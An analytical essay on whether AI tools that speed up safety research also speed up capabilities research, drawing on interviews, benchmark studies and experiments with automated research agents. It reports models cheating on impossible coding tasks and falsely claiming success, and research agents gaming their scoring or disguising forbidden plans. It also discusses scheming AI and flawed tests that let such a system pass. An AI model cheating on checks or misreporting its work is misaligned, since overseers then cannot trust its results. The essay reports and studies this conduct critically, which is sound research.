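In the March 2024 interviews mentioned earlier, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each staff member, each thinking 30 times as fast, while the supply of chips grew at its usual rate. That is 900 times the labour. Although most saw experiment time as the main constraint, they thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. One expected ten years of progress in four or five, and another expected sixty years in three.

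If the weights are equal and *σ* is 1, 900 times the labour gives 30 times the progress. Even the most optimistic of them expected a smaller gain, which implies that chips hold research back more than this. With equal weights, a 2-fold gain corresponds to a *σ* of 0.5 and a 20-fold gain to about 0.93. Alternatively, *σ* could be 1, and the same gains would then correspond to labour shares of 0.10 and 0.44. If labour and chips are complements, each extra percent of labour adds more progress in a small speed-up than in a 900-fold one, so these shares are probably too low for a tool that speeds researchers up only a little.

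The interviewees also guessed at the effect of particular improvements, including one close to what the experiment tool does. If experiments had no bugs, one thought the experimental part of a project would go 5% faster, another said 30% faster, and two said 2 to 5 times as fast. Large runs would gain little, because researchers remove most bugs in small trials first. Small experiments would gain most, because coding time usually limits them. But results from small experiments can fail to hold for larger models. One interviewee thought that training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-2.

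The five interviewees are a weak sample because they came from the interviewers' own network, and Forethought thinks they represent researchers who expect fast progress. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with researchers conducted for Epoch AI in the same period. Most predicted that AI able to pass the engineering tests then in use would significantly accelerate AI research. Researchers can evidently regard chips as the main constraint and still expect extra labour to help a good deal.

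### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland suggest imagining a laboratory with much less labour, because people find it hard to imagine one with vastly more. NormalCorp is a future AI company with 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none better than NormalCorp's median, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all as good as the best human researchers, and fifty years. All three have the same total compute.

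Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. If that is right and the present amount of labour isn't special, AutomatedCorp should be at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp only a little faster has to explain why the returns to labour run out at exactly the level of human researchers. Aliens who thought fifty times more slowly than people could make the same argument about their own laboratories and wrongly conclude that returns run out at their speed.

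The CES formula shows how the returns to extra labour could still run out. With equal weights on labour and chips and an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory with a fiftieth of the labour makes progress about 25 times more slowly, while one with fifty times the labour is less than twice as fast. This is because the formula starts from a point where labour and chips are in balance, and moving away from balance in either direction wastes one of them. Greenblatt and Lifland give a similar example of a farm that would suffer badly with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much.

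They doubt that laboratories are at such a point. The compute available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current boom, and no narrow balance could have held throughout. They add that companies effectively can't pay for faster employees, so nobody chose the present speed of researchers. A commenter under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* called the argument from AlexNet a straw man, because the number of near-frontier experiments, which might be what limits progress, didn't grow over the same period.

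SlowCorp may also be a poor guide to AutomatedCorp. It has only a week to use methods designed for companies that have a year, and many ordinary training runs take longer than a week. An industry that had always been short of labour would have automated much more of its routine work and designed its training runs to finish sooner. It would still be slower than today's industry, but probably by much less than SlowCorp is, so the expected gain for AutomatedCorp is smaller too.

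Greenblatt and Lifland's guesses can still give an upper bound on the labour share. AutomatedCorp's staff are fifty times as fast and fifty times as numerous, but Greenblatt and Lifland count the extra numbers as only roughly a threefold gain, because so many people would get in each other's way. Labour then rises about 160-fold. If that makes progress 10 to 20 times as fast, each 1% of extra labour speeds up progress by 0.45% to 0.59% on average. The true figure would be lower, because some of the gain comes from better researchers.

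### A range for *a*

To a first approximation, *a* is the share of capabilities progress that comes from algorithms, multiplied by how strongly algorithmic progress responds to researchers' speed.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of progress from algorithms | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Rise in algorithmic progress when researchers work 1% faster | 0.20% | 0.33% | 0.60% |
| *a* | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

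The low estimate of algorithms' share of progress comes from Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, in which algorithms improved by a factor of 2.1 a year while compute grew by a factor of 4.1. The middle estimate uses yearly factors of 3 for algorithms and 4.5 for compute, and the high one uses the fastest estimated rate of algorithmic progress. In the row below, the middle figure is the share of costs that goes to salaries. The low figure allows for experiments taking a larger part of the budget than in 2024, and the high one is about what Greenblatt and Lifland's guesses imply.

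A defensible range for *a* today is therefore about 0.05 to 0.4, with 0.15 as a central guess. It would be close to zero if Whitfill and Wu's estimate for frontier-size experiments is right. The *a* of 0.8 in the earlier table, where effort mostly sets the pace, doesn't fit the present evidence. It would require algorithms to supply nearly all progress and chips to hardly limit research. If the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithms would supply all further progress, but chips could still limit research, and *a* would rise to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6.

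If dangerous systems are ten years away and a tool makes every capabilities researcher 1.5 times as fast, those systems arrive about seven months sooner with *a* = 0.15 and eighteen months sooner with *a* = 0.4.

Both figures assume that the faster pace lasts for the whole ten years, which is true only if research inputs have stopped growing. In the growth model that Cunningham and colleagues build on, a one-off speed-up while inputs are growing gives capabilities research a head start that levels off, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. The size of the head start depends on the return to research effort, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when effort doubles once. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9.

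With a return of 1 and the middle figure for labour, the tool eventually makes algorithms 14% more efficient than they would have been. Better algorithms and bigger training runs together now multiply effective compute by about 13 every year. At that rate, a 14% gain equals about three weeks of progress. If better models also help with research as much as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, it equals six or seven weeks. Inputs can't keep growing this fast for ten years, so for the central guess the time lost is probably between a few weeks and seven months.

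This analysis assumes a tool that gives a modest, one-off speed-up. If AI agents multiplied research labour thirtyfold, the elasticity would matter as much as the labour share. The value of *a* could then fall as chips became scarcer relative to labour, or stay high if labour could replace chips well. Agents that kept improving would also speed up research repeatedly, so the head start would keep growing.

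The labour share is the weakest number in the range, since it rests on one estimate of costs from 2024 and on guesses about imaginary companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could easily improve it by asking their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

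## Judging whether faster safety research produces more safety

To break even, *b*, the responsiveness of safety, must be at least as large as *a*. Suppose a tool doubles the speed of researchers in both fields. If *a* is 0.15, capabilities progress runs 2^0.15, or about 1.11, times as fast, so safety researchers must make useful progress 11% faster to break even. If *a* is 0.4, they must make it 32% faster.

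A group working twice as fast can finish twice as many projects without learning anything more about keeping AI systems safe. Nobody can measure useful safety progress directly, so anyone estimating *b* has to look at how researchers in an area tell good work from bad.

### What makes progress reliable

A reliable method for making progress needs a target that matters, a feedback signal that tracks the target, and results that other people can build on. *Pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, comes close to having all three. The model reads text and predicts each next word or piece of a word. Its *prediction loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what came next. The loss on a word is 2.08 if the model gave the right word a probability of 1/8, and 1.79 if the probability was 1/6.

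Someone who tries an idea on a small model can see within hours whether the loss fell, and if it did, others can build on the code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a project in which AI agents rewrite a small model's training code themselves and check a fixed score after every trial.

A lower loss has usually meant a more capable model, so researchers who work faster can make progress faster without having to argue about every result. Loss is still an imperfect signal, because customers pay for useful answers rather than a low loss, and work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that some of the most valuable methods look unremarkable in small models.

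Alignment theory addresses an important problem, but researchers get very little evidence of whether they are making progress on it. For example, nobody has a self-rewriting AI on which to test the theory that Yudkowsky wanted. Mathematicians can prove that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe a real system.

Alignment researcher Abram Demski shows the difficulty in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a post from early 2025. He thinks highly of logical induction, a mathematical account of reasoning under uncertainty, because it has formal guarantees, but he calls it only "plausible" that its ideas would improve the reasoning of modern AI. He also thinks the field lacks a good formal model of what it would mean to solve the hardest safety problems.

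Fields can recover from long periods of error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics corrects its errors better than psychology does because its hypotheses are easier to test. In alignment, the most informative test would be to deploy a very capable and possibly misaligned system, and people might not survive a bad result.

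### Three kinds of work at twice the speed

Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For the easiest kind to evaluate, they only need to check whether a number went up. In ordinary empirical science, they check whether an experiment tests the hypothesis and whether a theory predicts new results. In *conceptual research*, experiments and formal proofs don't help much, so people have to judge an argument by thinking about it. Safety research includes all three kinds, and *b* can differ widely between them.

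Several public benchmarks measure *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its users' mistakes, so training a model not to do it is mostly a matter of raising a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents this job among others. An agent proposes a training method, trains a small model for half an hour, gets a score and tries again. If the whole loop ran twice as fast, including the training, the agents would reach any given score in half the time, so *b* can be close to 1 for such work. Once the scores level off, *b* falls, and somebody has to build a harder test before extra speed helps much.

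Kirgis and colleagues studied one question that is closer to ordinary science: how the characters, or *personas*, that a language model can adopt are structured, and how well developers can control them. Researchers can train a trait into a model and measure whether its other behaviour changes. They still have to judge which traits deserve study and what the pattern of results means. If they ran experiments twice as fast, they could drop wrong hypotheses sooner, provided they also interpreted the results twice as fast.

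Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this kind of safety research. Researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model and quickly try again, which biologists can't do with a brain.

A good example of conceptual work is what Bowkis and colleagues call an *overall safety assessment*. This is an estimate, drawn from all the evidence, of the probability that a new AI system is not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Making it requires judging how much an honesty test on today's model shows about a more capable successor. A team working twice as fast could write two assessments, but if the two differed, no experiment short of deploying the system would settle which was right. Faster work might still help if the team spent the time saved looking for objections, since a good objection can change people's minds without an experiment. I would be surprised if that brought *b*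 anywhere near 1.

Research can move between these kinds. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it made predictions about Mercury's orbit that astronomers could check. Early proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors were only arguments, but researchers later found ways to test parts of them. A tool that helps someone turn an argument into an experiment may therefore raise *b* more than one that helps them write more arguments.

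Suppose, with invented values, that *b* is 0.8 for raising numbers, 0.5 for empirical science and 0.1 for conceptual work. If each supplies a third of safety progress and any of them can make up for the others, *b* for the whole field is about 0.47, well above the 0.15 needed for the tool to avoid doing harm when it spreads fully. If a safe system requires all three, conceptual work limits overall progress, so the field's *b* is close to 0.1 and the tool does slight harm.

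### Scores that rise with capability

A benchmark can give a clear signal and still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything besides general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 capability test results on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and −1 means they are reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

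| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
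| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A team that raises a TruthfulQA score may be doing work that the next, larger model would have made unnecessary. In that case, doubling the team's speed makes the score rise twice as fast but adds hardly any safety, because the improvement would have arrived anyway before AI became dangerous.

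Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research. Their data support only the narrower claim that intuition is bad at predicting which benchmarks track capability. A correlation across different models doesn't show that a particular training method works only by making a model more capable. Researchers can check that by comparing one model before and after training. Ren and colleagues knew of this check but doubted that people would keep to it once a benchmark became popular.

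Later results are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. R-Judge's link to capability depended on how they scored the answers. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested, which is a reason to be cautious about small samples.

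A worse problem with R-Judge's headline score is that a program that labels every record "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. The benchmarks also rank models' safety differently. Llama-3.1-8B did best of 18 models at not completing harmful tasks, yet it correctly recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. A small model may also fail to complete harmful tasks because it is bad at completing tasks in general. Wang and colleagues are independent researchers who treat all their results as exploratory, but the "always unsafe" score is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on which models they tested.

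Many possible failures have no benchmark. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for risks that somebody had already defined. Only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. They also found that 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates, which count a rude answer and a catastrophic one as equal failures. Researchers who raise these scores faster will make models better at avoiding known mistakes, which is useful, but higher scores are little evidence that models will avoid mistakes nobody has thought of.

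### Convincing output that is wrong

Without a score, people have to judge work by whether it looks right. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom Demski quotes at length, thinks this is the most likely source of disaster. His argument is about *slop*, a dismissive word for AI output that takes little effort to produce and looks fine at first glance.

In Wentworth's story, a laboratory builds an AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align superintelligence. The AI gives a plausible but wrong answer. The team can't test the answer without building a superintelligence, and it has experience only with weaker systems. So even if neither the AI nor anyone at the laboratory is malicious, the laboratory adopts the answer, lets the AI improve itself further, and discovers the mistake too late.

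Demski finds this plausible partly because of his own attempts to use AI for mathematics. The proofs he got back often assumed what they were supposed to prove, and the errors took longer to find as the models improved. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he needed even longer to find the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1.

Those models are long out of date, and one person's impressions were never strong evidence. Mathematicians can also ask for a proof that a computer can verify, a remedy that most safety research lacks. But the underlying behavior persists in newer models. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but an AI that can't solve alignment would be in much the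 same position.

A commenter under *Anti-Slop Interventions?* thought the story was inconsistent because the AI's ideas for improving itself worked, while its ideas about safety sounded good but didn't work. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a change improves a system in the short run, so they can keep the ideas that work and discard the rest. Long-run effects, including whether the resulting system is safe, are harder to check. This is the same contrast as the one between pre-training and alignment theory, except that here the same AI works on both kinds of problem.

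The commenter also doubted that slop was the real problem, arguing that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, so AI assistants will probably fail to solve alignment in time. Whether they fail by saying something wrong or by saying "I don't know" would then hardly matter. Demski conceded that his argument depends on developers caring about the difference. An honest assistant makes a laboratory much safer if the laboratory would stop on hearing "I don't know", but doesn't help if it would carry on regardless.

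Demski wants safety researchers to help make AI more truthful and better at recognising what it doesn't know, even though this counts as capabilities work. The commenter replied that bringing useful and dangerous abilities forward by the same amount of time achieves nothing. If safety researchers only need better AI, they could wait six months for it. So the proposal helps only if an improvement makes research more trustworthy without removing one of the main obstacles to dangerous AI.

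### Moving to where tools work best

Tools can also change what people choose to work on. Suppose a field has 50 researchers doing measurable work and 50 doing conceptual work, and a new agent triples the speed of the first group but doesn't help the second. Measurable work becomes more rewarding, so 20 conceptual researchers switch to it. The amount of measurable work rises from 50 units to 210, and the amount of conceptual work falls from 50 to 30. Total output has more than doubled, but if conceptual problems are what limit progress toward safe AI, that progress has slowed to 60% of its old speed.

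Safety researchers may not switch like this. Funders could offset the shift by paying more for work that tools don't help with, and some researchers care about a problem too much to leave it.

AI agents themselves seem to favor familiar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods proposed by Chen and colleagues' agents were variations on one idea, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power-seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. The agents did change approach on some problems when another method scored better, and scores rose despite the narrow range of methods. For a known failure with good benchmarks, a familiar method may be enough. The narrow range is a bigger worry for problems on which published research has made little progress.

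### How speed can do harm

Even if nobody changes what they work on, *b* can be negative when faster work produces more undetected mistakes.

Suppose a group produces 20 results a year and a quarter of them are wrong. Reviewers check everything and catch four of the five errors, leaving 15 sound results and one bad one. The group then doubles its output to 40 results, but the reviewers still have time to check only 20, so they catch four of the ten errors. That leaves 30 sound results and six bad ones, and the share that is wrong rises from 6% to 17%.

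If each undetected error cancels the value of three sound results, the group's net contribution is 12 results a year both before the speedup (15 − 3) and after it (30 − 18). If errors do more damage than that, the group contributes less than it did before. Reviewers could prevent this by getting faster too, but the coding studies described earlier suggest that review tends to lag behind.

Combining many results can mislead even when each result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming. If the papers share a false assumption, they may all fail.

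A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming before it is tested. A safe system passes every test, while a scheming one has a one in three chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets any scheming system pass, the chance that it is scheming after ten passes is about 1 in 11.

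If the research went twice as fast, the developer would have twenty passed tests instead of ten. Someone who treated the tests as independent would put the risk at about 1 in 3.5 billion, but the actual risk would still be 1 in 11. The extra tests would make the system look far safer without adding any information, and a developer who would have hesitated after ten tests might go ahead after twenty. After the first ten tests, one study that looked for the shared flaw would be more useful than ten more tests that might all contain it.

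### Agents that fixed known failures

The strongest evidence that safety research can benefit from speed comes from Chen and colleagues. They chose ten well-studied failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing what the user wants) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. The agents shared their results on a forum so each could build on the others' findings.

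The agents tried to raise their score on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, its score is √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting a single test.

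Several other rules made cheating harder. Agents never saw the test questions and couldn't train the small model to copy a stronger one. A monitor read their code before each run. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also compared each model with its own untrained version, so the gains can't come from using a bigger model. This answers part of the objection from *Safetywashing*.

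The leading methods beat the untrained model on all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents had never tried to optimise. They mostly held up in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods that agents had developed against only one benchmark didn't generalise. The improvements were useful but incomplete, with the full setup closing 23% and 29% of the gap in comparison runs on sycophancy.

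For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. New runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

This comparison heavily favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, and a single trial run might have shown the author what to fix. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average,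 and doubling the attempts would raise that to about 2.9. The held-out benchmark and the later audits are therefore better evidence than the score the agents were trying to raise.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

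In a further test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating some 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for so few examples, but the audit covered only the behaviours that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and nobody tested whether the gains would persist after further training on other tasks.

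So *b* could be high for known failures with several good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on failures that appear only when an AI works on a task for days, because each trial would take much longer. They also point out that agents have no measurable target when a failure has no benchmark. In both cases, safety may progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

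### The same model on open questions

Kirgis and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 but got a very different result. They took the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was the question about personas, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. They gave each question to an agent, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and access to chips for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work.

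The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the experts Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

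The agents mostly failed at judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors', then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours based on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

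Both agents stopped before the deadline with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent, even though they rated their own papers below the standard for acceptance. Making them twice as fast would only have produced the same weak papers sooner.

Other AI systems gave the agents feedback on their drafts. One reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. If such reviewers can recognise good work, developers could train agents on their judgements, and *b* for open-ended research might rise quickly. But Kirgis and colleagues had two bad papers and no good ones, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

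These results also count somewhat against the slop argument. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating or misrepresentation, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the data went against them. The experts could see that the papers were dull and badly reasoned, but they had spent months on the same questions. An AI reviewing tool from Stanford gave early drafts lenient reviews, and both agents relied on them too heavily.

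Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave much the same result. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. The two studies also used different standards, since an agent can beat an untested human idea without producing anything a good conference would accept. Still, the results fit Carlsmith's distinction closely, because the same model did well when benchmarks measured its progress and badly when it had to decide for itself what counted as an improvement.

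Bowkis and colleagues think better agents won't necessarily remove the problem. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from *fuzzy* ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. But human judgement is systematically wrong on others, including many in alignment research.

If developers train an agent on people's approval of its research, it learns to avoid only the mistakes people notice. Its mistakes may also look unlike human ones. In one example, an agent's test for scheming has a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model will also tend to miss the same mistakes, which makes shared flaws like the one in the ten-test example more likely.

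They suggest two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't. Or they could split a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate a claim in front of a human judge. Neither method yet deals well with pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions.

This is an argument, not an experiment, and it is consistent with agents helping a good deal with crisp work. It also applies to human researchers, who make undetected mistakes too. It adds to the case of Kirgis and colleagues by giving a reason to expect that better-looking papers won't settle whether faster research produces more safety. Today's experts could see that the agents' work was poor, but they may find it harder to judge agents that write well.

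### Questions to ask about a research agenda

Someone deciding whether to speed up a particular line of safety research can learn a lot by asking the people who do it:

1. Would the next generation of models solve this problem anyway? If scores rise whenever models get larger, faster work adds little. A comparison of the same model before and after treatment is more informative than a comparison between models.
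2. How long does it take to find out that an idea was wrong? An answer in hours or weeks suggests that speed will help. If people can find out only by deploying a dangerous system, more speed mostly means more untested ideas.
3. Do independent experts agree about which results are good? A funder can test this by giving two of them the same ten results to rank separately.
4. Which of last year's results do other teams now rely on, and which have they discarded? A field that has done neither may be producing papers without learning from them.
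5. What would researchers do with the time they saved? Testing an assumption that many earlier results share is worth more than another result that depends on it.
6. Can checking keep up? If output doubles while the hours for review stay the same, somebody should estimate how many more errors will get through and what each could cost.
7. What happened the last time this area got more people, money or better tools? If it produced more results that outsiders use, *b* is probably well above zero. If it produced only more papers, there is little reason to expect a faster tool to do better.

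## Estimating how much of the speed-up reaches capabilities researchers

The spillover, *s*, compares how much faster two whole fields become:

*s* = ln(speed-up of capabilities research as a whole) / ln(speed-up of safety research as a whole).

If a tool makes safety research 1.5 times as fast and capabilities research 1.2 times as fast, *s* is ln 1.2 / ln 1.5, or 0.45. A tool's publisher can count downloads but rarely knows who downloaded it, so in practice *s* comes from guesses about how many capabilities researchers will use the tool and how much it will help each of them.

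### How help spreads

Open software is the simplest way for a speed-up to reach capabilities researchers, and published methods spread almost as easily once people notice them. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post arguing against safety researchers doing capabilities work, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the trick. Once it became public, AI companies trained their models to reason this way, which made them considerably more capable.

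AI agents probably shorten that delay. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model is given a published paper's code and data and must reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. A company that wants to try a method from a safety paper can now leave much of the work to an agent.

People also take skills with them when they change jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, and that coaching makes 50 of the safety researchers 1.5 times as fast. If those 50 move to capabilities, they add less than 0.4% to capabilities labour, while safety loses 5% of its people. The loss to safety is usually the bigger problem. But counting heads greatly understates the effect of a few people. Dario Amodei was Christiano's manager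 at OpenAI during early work on learning from human feedback, and he later co-founded Anthropic.

AI companies sell their products to anyone who pays, and their own staff usually get access first. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports how much Anthropic was using its own model to write code by June 2026.

Finally, safety results can improve products. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both fields, includes work on factual accuracy, instruction following and resistance to attacks. It also gives product launches as a reason for capabilities researchers to take up alignment. This route can do harm even when *a* is low, because a company that sells more can buy chips that faster researchers may otherwise have to wait for. The formula leaves this effect out, so it may understate the harm from safety research that makes products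 more attractive.

### A shorter loop helps anyone who runs experiments

A researcher has an idea, writes the code, runs it, reads the result and uses it to choose the next idea. Suppose writing the code takes two days, running it takes one and reading the result takes another. If a tool cuts the coding to half a day, each round takes two and a half days instead of four, so the researcher completes 1.6 times as many rounds in a year. The arithmetic is the same for a safety researcher measuring how often a model lies and a capabilities researcher measuring how well it predicts text.

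In April 2026 Anthropic demonstrated such a loop on a safety problem. According to The Next Web, nine agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in a week. A company could use the same agents to raise a capabilities score instead.

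Capabilities researchers may gain less than this suggests because some tools save time only on safety tasks, which is a reason to expect a low *s*. For example, a library of tests for deception saves no time for someone who never tests for deception, although a general program for running the tests might. Capabilities researchers also often wait for large runs, but *a* already includes that wait, so lowering *s* for it as well would count it twice.

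### The share-of-the-field argument

Safety researchers do most of the safety research and only a little of the capabilities research. A tool that only they use will still speed up some capabilities work, but it will barely change total capabilities progress. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, similarly expects incidental capabilities progress from safety research to be a small part of the total, because few people do safety research, they aren't trying to speed up capabilities, and parallel work on capabilities has diminishing returns.

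Suppose the tool makes its users 1.5 times as fast and reaches 5% of capabilities labour. Total capabilities labour then rises by half of 5%, or 2.5%, so *s* is ln 1.025 / ln 1.5, or about 0.06. The table shows what happens as more people adopt the tool.

| Safety researchers who use the tool | Capabilities labour it reaches | Speed of safety research | Speed of capabilities research | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
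| All | 5% | 1.5 | 1.025 | 0.06 |
| All | 20% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| All | 50% | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| All | All | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Half | 80% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.51 |

The share-of-the-field argument therefore applies only to help that stays with safety researchers. If everyone adopts a published tool, *s* is 1 no matter how small the safety field is.

In the last row, capabilities researchers gain more as a group even though each user gains the same. This could easily happen with AI agents. A large company can pay to run many of them and has engineers to connect them to its code, while a small safety group may still be waiting for access. The spillover would be higher still if the agents also suited the company's work better than the safety group's.

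The table weights everyone's labour equally. If the 5% of capabilities labour that the tool reaches includes people whose ideas set the direction for everyone else, that 5% may account for 20% of progress, and *s* would be about 0.24 instead of 0.06. This is a fair objection to applying the argument to earlier safety researchers, some of whom helped found and lead today's AI companies. It matters less for a typical newcomer, because those companies now employ thousands of people who already take advanced AI seriously.

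### The dispute over human feedback

The best historical test of the argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017 because he thought harder alignment methods would need the same ingredients. By the end of 2022, RLHF was part of ChatGPT, which UBS analysts estimated had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

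In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano still defended RLHF research. He wildly guessed that his work between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that avoiding it would have let people underestimate AI for longer, making later progress more sudden. He argued that researchers learn more by building a basic solution and studying how it fails than by speculating about the failure.

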